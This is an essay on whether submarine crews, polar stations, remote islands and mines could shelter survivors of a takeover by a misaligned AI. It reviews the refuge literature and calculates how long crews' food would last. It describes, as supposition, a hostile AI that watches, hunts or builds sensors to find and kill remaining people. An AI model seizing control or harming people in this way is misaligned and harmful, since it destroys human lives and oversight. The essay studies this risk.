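# Nuclear submarines, remote islands and polar stations as ready-made refuges

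## The four settings and the adversary they are measured against

In the study of global catastrophes, a refuge is a place where a small group could survive while most of humanity died, and from which they or their descendants could later rebuild. Most proposals involve building something new, such as a deep bunker or a settlement on Mars. A ready-made refuge is a setting where people already live in isolation, because of their work or because their ancestors settled there, and which might keep people alive through a catastrophe.

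The catastrophe considered here is a world takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If that happened, who already lives far enough away to survive, and for how long? The second question is harder. Nearly all of these people rely on deliveries, so their survival depends heavily on their endurance, meaning how long they could live without any.

A submarine on patrol or a polar station in July has one advantage over an empty bunker, which is that its people are already inside. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) includes a continuous population among the qualities of a good refuge, since nobody can count on enough warning to get inside.

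### Missile submarines

A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that hides at sea with long-range nuclear missiles, so that its country could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Six countries operate them.

The United States has by far the most people under water. It has 14 Ohio-class submarines, with eight to ten on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The U.S. Navy lists a crew of 15 officers and 144 enlisted sailors per boat, which puts roughly 1,270 to 1,590 people on patrol. That estimate may be slightly high, because *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) counts 30 to 36 patrols a year, most lasting about 77 days, which would keep only six to eight boats out on average. Exercises and other trips could account for the difference.

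Britain and France each keep at least one submarine at sea. The Royal Navy (2026) reported that a British submarine that came home in April 2026 carried 140 people. Newsday (2026) reported that French submarines have crews of about 110 and that France has had one on patrol at all times since 1972.

Russia has the second-largest fleet and the least certain numbers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 13 boats and estimate that one or two of each of the two classes are in maintenance at any given time. But the number of boats fit for sea can be much higher than the number at sea. Kristensen (2013), in *Russian SSBN Fleet*, used American naval intelligence data to show that the nine boats of that time made only five patrols in 2012, barely enough to keep one at sea continuously. The fleet has modernised since, so that figure is a weak guide to current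 patrols. Each newer Russian boat at sea adds a crew of about 107, according to The Barents Observer.

China has six boats, and the Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", but there are gaps. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that satellite images showed four or five of the six in port on several occasions, and that all six were in port on 8 March 2026, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. India commissioned its third boat in April 2026. *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (Clarke, 2026) cites an analyst's view that a country needs at least three boats to keep one at sea while the other two are in maintenance or transit. India does not yet keep one at sea continuously, according to The Strategist's *With its third SSBN, India edges closer to continuous at-sea deterrence*.

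The American, British and French crews therefore total between 1,500 and 1,850 people on an ordinary day, more than four-fifths of them American. A few Russian and Chinese boats could bring the total to about 2,000.

These numbers differ from those in the main study of submarines as refuges, Turchin and Green's *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), which proposed adapting military submarines. It counted about 38 large missile submarines in the world, 18 of them Ohios. The world total is now 44. The Ohio count was too high even then, because it included four that the U.S. Navy had converted to carry cruise missiles; the Navy's *Submarine Force Facts* lists 14 ballistic missile boats and four guided-missile ones. The study's estimate of about 1,000 people on ten boats at sea also looks low, since its own crew figure of 155 would give 1,550. These differences don't change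 the order of magnitude.

### Antarctic stations, islands and mines

Roughly a thousand people stay in Antarctica through the winter months, when ships and aircraft cannot reach them, spread over about 40 year-round stations. Most stations house a few dozen people or fewer in winter. The American station at the South Pole has around 40, and aircraft normally don't land there from mid-February until about the end of October. McMurdo, the American base on the coast, is the largest, with well over a hundred. The continent's population is several times larger in summer, so the timing of a catastrophe would determine how many people were caught there and how much food and fuel they had to share.

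Even well-known remote islands have few residents. Tristan da Cunha, a British territory in the South Atlantic, has a little over 200 and no airstrip, and the voyage from Cape Town takes about a week. Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, had around 50 residents when Turchin and Green surveyed possible island refuges in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, and now has closer to 40. They rate Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, among the most suitable islands for long survival. It is about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion and has no airport, and a round trip by ship takes 28 days. About 45 people live there, all at a scientific station.

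The term "islanders" covers two different groups. People on Tristan and Pitcairn have families, gardens and fishing boats, and expect to grow old there. Kerguelen has a rotating staff, so life there is more like life at an Antarctic base than life on Tristan or Pitcairn.

Mines are the most loosely defined of the four settings. Fly-in mines operate in northern Canada, Alaska and the Australian interior, where companies house workers in camps for a few weeks at a time and then fly them out. A camp may hold from a few hundred to about two thousand people. Deep underground mines offer a different kind of shelter. The deepest, the Mponeng gold mine in South Africa, goes down about four kilometres, but its miners go home after their shifts to places within easy reach of Johannesburg. Nobody lives underground in a mine, and few mines are both remote and deep.

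### Surface independence

Baum and colleagues propose surface independence as the gold standard for how well a refuge shields its people. They define it as complete isolation from the Earth's surface. In practice, this means living without air, food, water or energy from the surface. Such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space. It would protect its people from the catastrophe and from dangerous outsiders who survived it.

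A refuge's inhabitants must store their food, grow it under lights or synthesise it chemically. Baum and colleagues say that stores take up space, photosynthesis can weaken the refuge's isolation, and synthetic food may be unpleasant to eat. An underground refuge must also get rid of the heat it generates, or it will slowly overheat.

Of the four settings, only the submarine meets this standard, and only for a time. Its reactor supplies power for years. The crew use electricity to split water for oxygen, and they make drinking water by desalinating seawater. The cold sea carries off the waste heat. The Royal Navy's *Silent night for the silent service* (2025) also says that submarines generate their own air and water. But the crew must load food in port, and partly for this reason Turchin and Green estimate that today's military submarines can stay independent of the surface for three to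 four months.

The other settings fall short in different ways:

| Setting | People | Air | Fresh water | Food | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines at sea | About 1,500 to 2,000 in all | Made on board | Made on board | Stores from port | Reactor |
| Antarctic stations in winter | About 1,000 in all | Outside air | Mostly melted snow and ice | Stores from summer deliveries | Mostly imported fuel |
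| Small remote islands | About 40 to 250 on each | Outside air | Rain, streams and wells | Local food and imports | Mostly imported fuel |
| Remote or deep mines | Hundreds to thousands at each | Outside air, driven below by fans | Local or piped supply | Regular deliveries | Imported fuel or the grid |

Deep mines look like bunkers, but heat limits their use as refuges. Temperature rises by an average of about 25°C per kilometre of depth, and Turchin and Green argue that this makes a sealed bunker deeper than one kilometre extremely difficult. Miners can work far below that only because machinery at the surface sends down cooled air, chilled water or ice. If the power failed, the bottom of the mine would soon become unlivable.

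By the stricter definition, islands have no surface independence, because islanders breathe the same air as everyone else and grow their food in the open. In their island paper, Turchin and Green describe islands as partly surface-independent because the sea separates them from the continents, even though ships and aircraft can still reach them. That is a useful point about distance, which is a separate property from surface independence.

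Surface independence also does not guarantee long endurance. A submarine can operate cut off from the surface, but it runs short of food within months. Pitcairn has supported a small community for about 200 years without such independence, although an earlier population there died out. Surface independence matters most when the surface becomes deadly. If the air stays breathable and crops still grow, an ordinary village may outlast even the most advanced submarine.

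### Three levels of adversary

The adversary is a misaligned AI that has taken control and can read the world's satellites, undersea sensors and communications. No AI system controls the world's sensors or armed forces today, so everything said here about what this adversary could do is supposition. "An AI in control" could mean very different amounts of power, so it helps to define three levels.

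A **watching adversary** can read the sensors that exist today, such as imaging satellites and seabed microphones, but has nothing to send. It can also search the archives that people left behind, including station supply lists and shipping schedules. Even these sources can reveal a lot, and analysts accounted for all six Chinese submarines in March 2026 from satellite images alone. However, an empty berth doesn't show where the submarine went.

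A **hunting adversary** can also send vehicles to search and attack. It controls some share of existing aircraft, drones, ships, submarines and missiles, either directly or through people who operate them on its behalf. It can investigate an unidentified heat source on an island, or drop listening buoys along a submarine's likely route. But its equipment is limited. Vehicles need fuel, spare parts and crews or robots to service them, and a ship that spends a month searching the Southern Ocean can't do anything else during that time.

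A **building adversary** can make new sensors and vehicles in quantity, so it is not limited to existing fleets and networks. It could fill an ocean with cheap underwater drones if it had a reason to. People hiding from it become less safe over time, because a hiding place that would be excellent against today's sensors might be worthless against those of 20 years later.

One AI could pass through all three levels. It might start with access to other people's sensors, then acquire vehicles, and later build factories. A submarine crew with three months of food might run out before the AI could do more than watch, while islanders who survived for generations would eventually face whatever it had become. The levels describe only the AI's abilities. Whether it would care about a few dozen people on a cold island is a separate and much less settled question.

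### Three ways of dying

People in these settings could die from a direct attack, from the side effects of events elsewhere, or because their supplies ran out. A setting can protect well against one of these threats and not at all against another.

In a direct attack, the adversary finds the people and kills them, or destroys something they cannot live without, such as a station's generators in midwinter. This requires at least a hunting adversary.

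Side effects of an adversary's actions can harm the people in a refuge even if the adversary doesn't intend to harm them or know they are there. A disease released against cities might travel to an island with migratory birds or on a drifting ship with sick passengers. Strict quarantine can sometimes work. Turchin and Green cite New Caledonia and American Samoa, which had no deaths from the 1918 influenza. But quarantine can't protect an island from a change in climate, and they also warn that a fall of a few degrees in global temperature could cover most islands towards the poles with permanent ice. A submerged crew would be much safer for as long as they could stay down, because the ocean warms slowly and dilutes whatever falls into it.

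The end of supplies is the least conspicuous of the three. If the ports stopped working, or the AI took the ships and fuel for its own purposes, the next delivery would not arrive. A deliberate blockade counts as the same case, since it would leave the people inside with the same food and fuel. The timing is easier to estimate than for the other two because it depends largely on what is in the storeroom, how many people are eating, and which machine breaks first.

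Hunger can also lead to the other two. A submarine crew that runs out of food has to surface and find a harbour, where they may meet the disease, the cold or the adversary they had spent months avoiding.

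## Three views of what existing isolated settings are worth

For nearly twenty years, researchers have argued about whether refuges are worth spending money on, mostly with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war in mind. Both sides accept that submarine crews and remote islanders would survive many disasters that killed most other people.

Some see the existing settings as a cheap reserve that small changes would improve. Others think refuges add little, because most catastrophes are either too weak to make them necessary or too strong for them to withstand. A third possibility is that people in remote places might survive a hostile AI because it would gain nothing by killing them, though this reasoning doesn't apply to an asteroid.

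### A cheap reserve worth improving

The economist Robin Hanson made an early mathematical case for refuges. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the draft of a book chapter that appeared a year later, started from the observation that many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law. The chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s is

P(S > s) = k s^(−α)

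where k reflects how common that type of disaster is, and α how quickly the large ones become rare. When α is below one, the rare giant events account for most of the expected harm. Hanson used a published estimate of 0.41 for deaths in wars. If the law holds at the extreme, most expected war deaths come from wars that kill a large share of humanity.

Nobody has data on events that large, so Hanson compared two guesses about them. In one, people differ little in their ability to survive. A disaster kills S people until S reaches the world population T, and beyond that point it kills everyone. In the other, people differ a great deal, and the number of deaths D follows

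1/D = 1/S + 1/T

The number of survivors is then T²/(S + T). With eight billion people, a disaster whose nominal severity equals the population would leave half of them alive, and a disaster ten times as severe would leave about 730 million. Fewer than 100 people would survive only if the severity were about 80 million times the population.

Hanson's results depend heavily on which of these guesses is used. They give roughly a one in a thousand chance per year of a disaster that kills everyone if people differ little, but less than one in three million if they differ a lot. In the second case, the chance of ending up with fewer than 100 people, which he assumes is too few for humanity to recover, is one in 500,000. He calls the analysis crude, and the figures are best read as an illustration.

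Hanson lists geographic distance, which isolated settings provide, and stockpiled wealth among the things that could make some people much harder to kill than others. If these differences are large, a catastrophe could leave a population close to the number needed for recovery, and a few extra survivors might decide whether it recovers. In his example, halving the number needed for recovery would do as much good as making such disasters about 25 per cent less frequent.

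Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with plenty of supplies and ways to watch the surface and block the entrance. He suggested filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. He argued that a hundred people can't run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and most of their books would describe things they had no use for. By that standard, the families on Tristan da Cunha and Pitcairn would be better suited to a refuge than a submarine crew, because they already garden and fish.

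He also assumed that the hundred survivors would be close together. If they were scattered and couldn't reach each other, he thought it might take many thousands to save humanity. This is a reason not to add up the populations of the different settings. A thousand people wintering at 40 stations live in 40 small groups, most of which have no way to travel to the next station.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if the risk is very low, because it preserves the value of all future lives. He also suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quotes Matheny's statement that, as far as he knows, nobody has built a "self-sufficient, remote, permanently occupied refuge" against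 the various threats of extinction. Matheny cited Hanson's view that a refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. They would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but he considered that a small setback compared with extinction. Tristan and the year-round polar stations are remote and permanently occupied, but not self-sufficient.

Turchin and Green turned this general case into a series of steps that begins with submarines navies already own. Their main estimates are:

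| Step | Time without the surface | People | Cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | 3–4 months | About 1,000 | Nothing extra | Now |
| Survival as an additional mission | 4 months | About 1,000 | $1–100 million | 2020 |
| One old submarine converted | 6 months | 100–300 | About $1 billion | 2025 |
| One new submarine built as a refuge | 2 years or more | 200–500 | $2 billion | 2030 |
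| A fleet of about ten refuge submarines | 2 years or more | 2,000–5,000 | $100 billion | 2040 |
| The same fleet, each with a port island | 50 years | 2,000–5,000 | $200 billion | 2040–2050 |

They describe these figures as preliminary, and some are hard to reconcile. Ten submarines at $2 billion each would cost $20 billion, a fifth of their figure for the fleet. They estimate that a converted submarine could last six months, but also calculate that an Ohio-class submarine could carry five years of food if supplies replaced its missiles.

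Turchin and Green think unmodified submarines would be refuges only by accident, and not very good ones for rebuilding a population, since few of the crew are women. The cheapest improvement would keep the submarines on military duty while navies made half of each crew women, loaded seeds, educational books and several tonnes of survival equipment, and trained the crews for life after a catastrophe. They estimate that this would create 20 to 60 refuges if most of the world's submarines took part. Even at $100 million, it would cost a thousandth of the $100 billion they expected the United States to spend on new missile submarines over ten years.

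The next step is to convert a submarine that a navy is retiring. Workers would remove the weapons and secret equipment and fill the space with food, seeds and tools. Turchin and Green would include knives, hunting rifles, fishing nets, protective suits for the first trips ashore, and a freezer of sperm and eggs. They would paint the boat yellow, give it an international crew and perhaps a United Nations flag, and have it send out a sound signal so nobody mistook it for a warship. The crew could turn the signal off if hiding became safer. Turchin and Green doubted that a government would find $1 billion for this, and suggested raising money by selling tickets or making a reality television show.

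Turchin and Green propose giving each submarine a port island with a dock, stores and fertile ground. Their reason is that many catastrophes have a violent stage, which calls for a strong hull, and then a long period of contamination, which calls for somewhere to live. This is the most expensive step in the table, but a modest version might cost far less. In their island paper, they suggest storing seeds, books and data on the most suitable islands, and they point out that many isolated islands already have people, which could make survival there "almost free".

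Turchin and Green guess that submarine refuges would give humanity a 1 to 10 per cent chance of survival, depending on the catastrophe, but they don't derive this range from anything. For someone who values future generations as highly as Matheny does, even a 1 per cent chance could justify a cheap improvement.

But Turchin and Green's guess of 1 to 10 per cent does not cover an AI takeover by a malicious superintelligence, which they class as "always overkill", meaning that it would kill people in refuges as well.

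They make an exception for a weaker threat, a computer virus with some elements of AI that makes every moving machine attack people in a future with billions of connected robots and large numbers of military drones. The attack would end when the machines ran out of energy and could not make replacements, and submarines in remote parts of the ocean could survive it. Turchin and Green later described the same event from the point of view of people on a tropical island, who survive because the machines never detect them.

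In this scenario, the machines hunt people but can't resupply themselves. A submarine crew would still have to outlast them on three or four months of food.

### Too much damage or too little

Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the main critic of refuges. He argues against building new ones, partly because submarine crews and more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples already serve the same purpose. These peoples know how to live without modern technology and have little contact through which to catch a disease. Some live on islands, such as the Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands. He thinks it would be very hard for a catastrophe of the kind that refuges could help with to kill everyone in these groups at once.

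The COVID-19 pandemic offers some support for the idea that existing places can serve as refuges. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study of China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic, though neither is a small, remote community. This evidence applies only to disease, because border controls would not stop an armed attacker.

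Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that three things will all be true:

1. A global catastrophe will happen.
2. The people in the refuge will survive its initial effects.
3. They will have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone.

The first condition matters a lot to someone paying for a bunker, who loses the money if no catastrophe comes. It matters much less for the four existing settings, because navies, research agencies, mining companies and islanders keep them going for other reasons. Only the money spent on improvements would be lost.

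On the second condition, a submarine on patrol is well protected from most disasters, but one in port is as vulnerable as the port itself. Distance protects the more isolated islands, and polar stations in winter, from violence and disease on the continents. Remote mines are less isolated than they look, because aircraft bring in new workers every few weeks who could carry an infection. Deep mines offer good shelter from an explosion, but miners lose their cooling if the power fails.

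The third condition depends largely on how many other people survive. If a million people survived elsewhere, 150 submariners would add little, although their reactor and discipline might help others organise. Scientists at a polar station might contribute useful knowledge. Islanders have the farming and fishing skills that Hanson valued, but Beckstead notes that many farmers, hunters and isolated peoples would also have them. Miners have heavy machinery, but it is useful only while they have fuel and parts.

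If a hostile AI killed everyone outside the refuges, the people inside would have no one else to compete with or help. Any survivors would be essential to recovery, and the case for refuges would depend almost entirely on whether people in them could stay alive.

Beckstead uses these conditions to sort catastrophes. In an underkill scenario, so many people and resources remain that refuges hardly affect recovery. His clearest examples are earthquakes and hurricanes, but much larger disasters could also leave many people alive. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* considers extinction fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that kills 99.99 per cent of people, leaving about 800,000 alive.

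In an overkill scenario, people in refuges die too. Beckstead puts runaway AI in this category, along with alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology and physics experiments that destroy the planet. He also sets aside catastrophes such as climate change and nearby supernovae, because the environmental damage would last too long for people to wait out.

Beckstead finds only two proposed disasters that might kill everyone except the people in refuges: a pandemic engineered for that purpose, and cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. He doubts that either would kill everyone outside the refuges. He is more open to the idea that refuges could help after a food crisis or a social collapse, by keeping one well-organised group together with its food, tools and skills. Some later proposals focus on disease. The online reading list *Refuges* includes a 2022 bioweapons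 shelter project and a 2024 proposal for shelters against mirror-image bacteria, with materials that might cost as little as $10,000 per person.

His argument about AI is only two sentences long, much shorter than his argument about pandemics. He says such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". This is a claim about what an AI could do, and he doesn't discuss how long it would take to search the oceans, what else the AI might do with the same ships and aircraft, or whether it would want everyone dead. He may still be right about a building adversary, but a watching adversary couldn't kill anyone directly, and a hunting adversary might have great trouble with a submarine.

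### Whether the asteroid argument applies to an enemy

Turchin and Green replied that catastrophes between underkill and overkill are more important than Beckstead thought. They used asteroids as a rough model. Asteroids about 10 kilometres across are around 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometre across, and 100-kilometre asteroids are 30 times rarer again. If submarines would make the difference only for the 10-kilometre asteroids, then for every 900 smaller impacts there would be 30 in which submarines could save humanity and one that killed everybody. About 97 per cent of impacts would be underkill, 3 per cent would fall in between and 0.1 per cent would be overkill.

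The three per cent share fits Beckstead's claim that the middle is narrow, but it includes 30 of the 31 impacts large enough to threaten extinction. If the world faced such an impact, submarines would probably be useful.

This result depends on giant events being much rarer than large ones. With the exponent Hanson used for war deaths, a disaster ten times as severe is only about 2.6 times rarer. If refuges helped only across one tenfold range of severity, nearly two in five disasters severe enough to reach that range would exceed it. Turchin and Green acknowledge that their calculation doesn't work for some types of catastrophe.

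An attack by a purposeful enemy is one of those types. An enemy can choose how much force to use, check the result and try again, whereas an asteroid's size and the chance of a second impact don't depend on where people hide or whether they survive. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call the risk that a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody "agency risk". They point out that such an actor could anticipate survival plans and respond to them. An AI could read the published proposals, including Turchin and Green's comparison of 15 islands.

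Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that isolated, self-sufficient and continuously occupied underground refuges might still help against such an enemy. An AI might also stall partway through a takeover, or depend on factories and fuel supplies that its own attack had destroyed. Like the robot attack, these cases would fall between underkill and overkill.

But nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate how common such cases would be. An AI that survived could also come back for the remaining people years later, when it had better equipment. The asteroid percentages are therefore no guide to the chance that a refuge would work against an AI. At most, they support the general point that a terrible disaster can leave survivors.

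### Safety through unimportance

Beckstead's argument allows for an AI that could kill everyone but doesn't bother. Writers usually mention this possibility briefly, or in essays that reject it. *But why would the AI kill us?*, for example, raises the idea that an indifferent AI might have no reason to target people, then argues that it would destroy them anyway.

In their island paper, Turchin and Green take the hopeful view that hunting down small, remote groups might not be worth a hostile AI's effort, as long as those groups were no immediate threat to its interests. Two years earlier they had written "always overkill", a noticeably bleaker view that left out whether the search would be worth the effort.

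The argument is clearest for Kerguelen, where the few dozen station staff have no weapons that could threaten an AI on another continent. Killing them would require a long voyage or a long-range weapon, and the AI would gain very little. It might need the ship or weapon more urgently elsewhere, especially during a takeover, when armies and governments could still fight back. The same reasoning would apply to hundreds of other small settlements.

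Preparation matters little in this argument. Stored seeds would help feed islanders, but would not make an AI less interested in them. Some preparations, such as a new bunker, a radio mast or a visiting submarine, might increase its interest by making an unimportant island look like a base.

During the Second World War, Germany used remote islands in the Arctic and the Southern Ocean as secret bases, and Turchin and Green report that the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there. Kerguelen was just as remote then, but the possibility that an enemy was using it made it worth a visit.

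Of the four settings, small islands and polar stations have the best claim to being unimportant. Mines have machinery and fuel that an expanding AI could use, and they may also contain useful metals. A missile submarine is at the other extreme, because its nuclear weapons give an enemy an obvious reason to find it. Turchin and Green's unarmed yellow submarine would be less threatening, but only if an AI believed it was unarmed.

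Being ignored would also protect people only from a deliberate attack. An AI with no interest in Kerguelen would have no reason to send the islands' supply ship. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects about half of humanity to survive a takeover on average, but it still predicts that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, if the AI held all the power and had no motive to spare people. A village of 200 people is harmless, but its descendants might not be, and Turchin and Green warn that an AI's assessment of the risk from remote groups might change over time.

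### Four questions

The disagreement between these views comes down to four questions, and the answers may differ from one setting to another.

A refuge's worth depends partly on how long people could live there without deliveries. The robot attack Turchin and Green describe is survivable only if the machines stop working before the food runs out. If an AI ignores a polar station, the people wintering there can live only as long as its stores last.

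These views make different assumptions about whether an adversary could find a refuge. Beckstead assumes that a runaway AI would have little trouble reaching survivors, while Turchin and Green assume that a robot army would fail to reach a submarine in the deep ocean. Both could be right, since they have different adversaries in mind.

The hope that remote people would be safe because they are unimportant depends most on the adversary's motive, meaning whether it would make the effort to harm them.

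Hanson assumes that 100 survivors living close together could become a lasting population. If he is too optimistic, an isolated setting might keep its people alive for decades and still not save humanity.

A setting needs favourable answers on both endurance and regrowth, but it may need only one of concealment and the AI's indifference. A submarine crew that nobody can find doesn't depend on the AI's indifference, but the people of Tristan da Cunha do, because their village is on the map.

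## How long a ballistic missile submarine crew could last

A missile submarine can make its own power, air and water for years, but the crew can eat only what they loaded in port. If deliveries stopped during a typical American patrol, the crew would have less than two months of normal meals left, or a little over three months if they halved their rations at once. British crews have recently stayed at sea for seven months, so people and machinery can last longer than three months with enough food.

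### Power, air and water

Fuel is the limit a crew would reach last. Turchin and Green estimate that an Ohio-class reactor can run for 15 to 20 years between refuellings, though the true figure is secret. A boat close to retirement has less fuel left, but even one year's worth would outlast the food on board. The Columbia class, which the United States is building to replace the Ohio class, will never need refuelling, and Turchin and Green expect its reactor to run for 40 to 50 years. This would not help a crew last longer, because their food would still run out within months.

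The crew get their oxygen from water by electrolysis and discharge the hydrogen into the sea. An adult uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so an Ohio crew of 155 needs about 130 kilograms a day, which takes about 146 kilograms of water. The electrolysis needs roughly 40 kilowatts, a trivial load for a reactor that drives a ship of more than 18,000 tonnes. Desalinated seawater supplies the electrolysers, galley, showers and steam plant. The crew can't run out of seawater, so they have oxygen and fresh water for as long as the machines keep working.

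Carbon dioxide would kill the crew long before they used up the oxygen in the air, so they have to remove it continuously. Turchin and Green say that submarines typically do this with a chemical reaction that uses up its ingredients, and that years of survival would require many tons of them. If that were so, it would be a serious problem. Lithium hydroxide, a common absorbent, takes up carbon dioxide in this reaction:

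2 LiOH + CO₂ → Li₂CO₃ + H₂O

A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, and absorbing each kilogram takes about 1.09 kilograms of lithium hydroxide. A crew of 155 would therefore use about 170 kilograms of lithium hydroxide a day and more than 300 tonnes in five years.

But that is the emergency supply, and for routine use nuclear submarines have had regenerable scrubbers for decades. A fan blows the boat's air through a cool solution of monoethanolamine, an amine that binds carbon dioxide. The scrubber then heats the solution to release the gas, which a compressor pushes overboard, and cools the solution for reuse. The crew have to replace any amine that breaks down or escapes, but they need far less of it than they would of lithium hydroxide. Carbon dioxide removal therefore depends mostly on pumps, heaters and compressors, with a modest stock of chemicals.

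If the air machinery failed, the crew could still survive by coming up to ventilate the boat, as long as the outside air was safe to breathe and no hostile force was watching the surface.

### Patrols of up to 217 days

Turchin and Green wrote in 2017 that the longest known stay under water was three months, although elsewhere in the paper they give the Ohio class three to six months. The three-month figure was already out of date. The American submarine USS Pennsylvania returned in June 2014 from a 140-day patrol, then the longest by an Ohio-class boat, as Arendes (2014) reported in *Pennsylvania Gold Sets New Record for Longest Ohio-class SSBN Patrol*. Such patrols are unusual for American crews. The U.S. Navy ranked a 132-day patrol by USS Alabama as the fourth longest by the class.

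British crews have stayed at sea much longer. Zane Utley, a former submarine chef, told Forces News that the record was 131 days when he joined HMS Vengeance in about 2018, and that his crew then raised it to 142 (*Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?*). Forces News' *HMS Vengeance* reported patrols of 195 days in 2023 and 201 days in 2024. A 204-day patrol ended in March 2025, and Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025) noted that the last eight British patrols had all lasted more than five months. Another boat came home that October after 203 days, according to Army Recognition's *Royal British Navy's 203-day nuclear submarine patrol signals longer and riskier rotations*.

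The two longest patrols ended in 2026. HMS Vanguard returned in April after 205 days and HMS Vengeance in November after 217, according to The Maritime Executive's *217 Days Underwater* (2026). Vengeance had left on 12 April with a crew of about 140.

The Royal Navy's patrols have grown longer because it must keep one of its four ballistic missile submarines at sea, and the others have spent longer than planned under repair. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*, cite a report that Vengeance stayed out at least a week longer than intended because its relief developed a fault and turned back. According to The Maritime Executive, shorter patrols may soon return, since three British boats were at sea together in October.

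These patrols prove that a crew can last seven months on its own supplies only if nobody delivered food along the way, which is uncertain. Euronews' *217-day underwater patrol of UK's nuclear submarine HMS Vengeance worries experts* (2026) describes almost no contact with the outside world, and Altman and Newdick quote a report that Vengeance was submerged for all 217 days. Both accounts suggest that the crew lived on what they had loaded in port. But The EurAsian Times' *‘Serious Loss Of Life’ Feared By Medics* includes Navy Lookout's guess that six-month patrols relied on a delivery partway through.

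Evans (2024) reported in *Crew members on Royal Navy nuclear submarine left with ‘low supplies’* that a British boat ran short of food on a six-month patrol after a planned resupply at sea fell through. Senior staff reportedly asked sailors to hand in their chocolate and sweets, closed the boat's small shop to prevent hoarding, and told off-duty crew to sleep to burn fewer calories. Medical staff feared a "serious loss of life" if exhausted people made mistakes or fell asleep on critical duties.

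Evans was repeating an anonymous source in The Sun. Kefford gives a similar account in *Our nuclear submarines are spending too long at sea*, but she had worked on a story about the shortage the previous October, so the two accounts may not be independent. The Royal Navy called the claims "untrue", according to GB News' *Royal Navy's nuclear submarine sailors rationed food and shared sweets*. If the story is right, the submarine didn't carry enough food to feed its crew for six months, and the planners had counted on a delivery. A takeover could stop all such deliveries.

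### Food at a random point in a patrol

Utley says the freezer on Vengeance holds 90 days of food. Crews also carry tins and dry goods. Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025) cites reports that designers planned for these boats to carry three to four months of food. Defence Industry Europe's *Royal Navy submarine HMS Vanguard returns after 205-day patrol* puts the figure at about four months and adds that the crew packed extra food into unused spaces. The extra food would explain how the navy more than doubled the length of its patrols without rebuilding the boats.

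A catastrophe would probably happen partway through a boat's patrol, when the crew had already eaten some of the food. The U.S. Navy's *SUBPAC Commands* says that Ohio-class boats spend an average of 77 days at sea, followed by 35 days in port for maintenance. If one of them sailed with 90 days of food and deliveries everywhere stopped on day t of the patrol, the crew would have 90 − t days of normal meals left.

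If the catastrophe is equally likely to come on any day of the patrol, the crew would on average have been at sea for 38.5 days and have 51.5 days of food left. A crew that had just left port would have 90 days of food, and a crew about to go home would have 13. Half rations would double the average to 103 days, but only if the crew began rationing immediately.

They might not know that they should. British submariners receive one 40-word message from home each week, and the navy removes any bad news, according to Evans. If a crew wait d days before rationing and then eat a fraction r of normal meals, their food lasts

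d + (90 − t − d)/r days.

With a two-week delay and half rations, the average falls from 103 days to 89.

The crew could survive on half rations for that long, but it would be unpleasant. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy men lived on about 1,570 calories a day for 24 weeks, roughly half of what they had been eating. They lost about a quarter of their body weight and became weak, irritable and preoccupied with food. A submarine crew would have to run a nuclear reactor on half rations for about 15 weeks, then go ashore and look for food.

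The British patrols have the same problem. If a boat sailed with exactly enough food for 217 days, a catastrophe at a random moment would leave the crew with 108 days of normal meals on average, twice the American figure. But a crew caught in the last week would have almost no food left, and in a small fleet there might be no other boat at sea.

### Parts, hulls and overhauls

With enough food, breakdowns would probably be the next limit. The Royal Navy says the crew of a British boat operate and maintain more than 30 complex engineering systems. A nuclear submarine has about 70 major systems and roughly 100,000 critical components, according to Navy Lookout's *Getting boats to sea*, and no boat can carry a spare for every component. Turchin and Green suggest that a purpose-built refuge should have duplicates of its most important machines, a larger stock of parts, and metal 3D printers to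 make the parts it lacks.

The U.S. Navy says that an Ohio can operate for 15 years or more between major overhauls, but the boat returns to port for maintenance after every patrol. At 77 days at sea and 35 in port, that makes nearly 50 visits over 15 years. Sailors can quickly swap whole machinery modules through the boat's three large hatches, but the replacements come from a warehouse ashore.

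Turchin and Green think that a submarine could last at most about five years without an overhaul in port. They don't show how they reached this number, but their reasons are plausible: seawater corrodes the hull, marine life grows on it, and machinery wears out. After seven months, Vengeance was covered in brownish-green growth and dripping rust. Altman and Newdick's photographs also show corrosion where the boat had lost some of the rubbery tiles that absorb sonar and muffle its own noise. The boat still got home, but losing tiles would make it harder for a crew to hide.

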